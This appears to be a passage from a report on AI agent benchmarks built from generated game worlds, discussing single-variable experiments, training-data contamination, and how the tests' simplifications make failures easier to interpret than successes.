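The most informative experiments on these agents changed only one feature of a generated world. Li and colleagues generated new instances under the same rule, Wang and colleagues removed the rule change, and Zhang and colleagues reversed the wording. Such experiments are much harder with a finished game designed by others. AstronautBench, for instance, uses *Outer Wilds*, whose world is far richer than any these generators produce, but agents may already know parts of it from their training data.

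The generated tests make learning easier in ways that real work usually doesn't. In Learn2Play Bench, the agent chooses from a list of valid actions, gets the same result from the same choices, and sees a score after a short episode. In AdaExploreBench, the agent starts with a description of every family of rules that could apply, and an experiment shows the payoff of all four actions at once. A new employee trying to find out why a client rejected a proposal can't rerun the meeting with a different one, and may wait months to learn whether the next proposal worked.

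Because of these simplifications, an agent's failure is easier to interpret than its success. An agent that can't find a stable rule when it can experiment without penalty and gets exact feedback is unlikely to find one when feedback is delayed and noisy, but an agent that does find the rule may still fail when evidence is scarce. Designers could test this by adding noise, delays or a penalty for each experiment to the same generator, one at a time. To find out whether the scores predict learning at work, researchers would also have to measure how much the same agents, in the same harnesses, improve over weeks at a real job.
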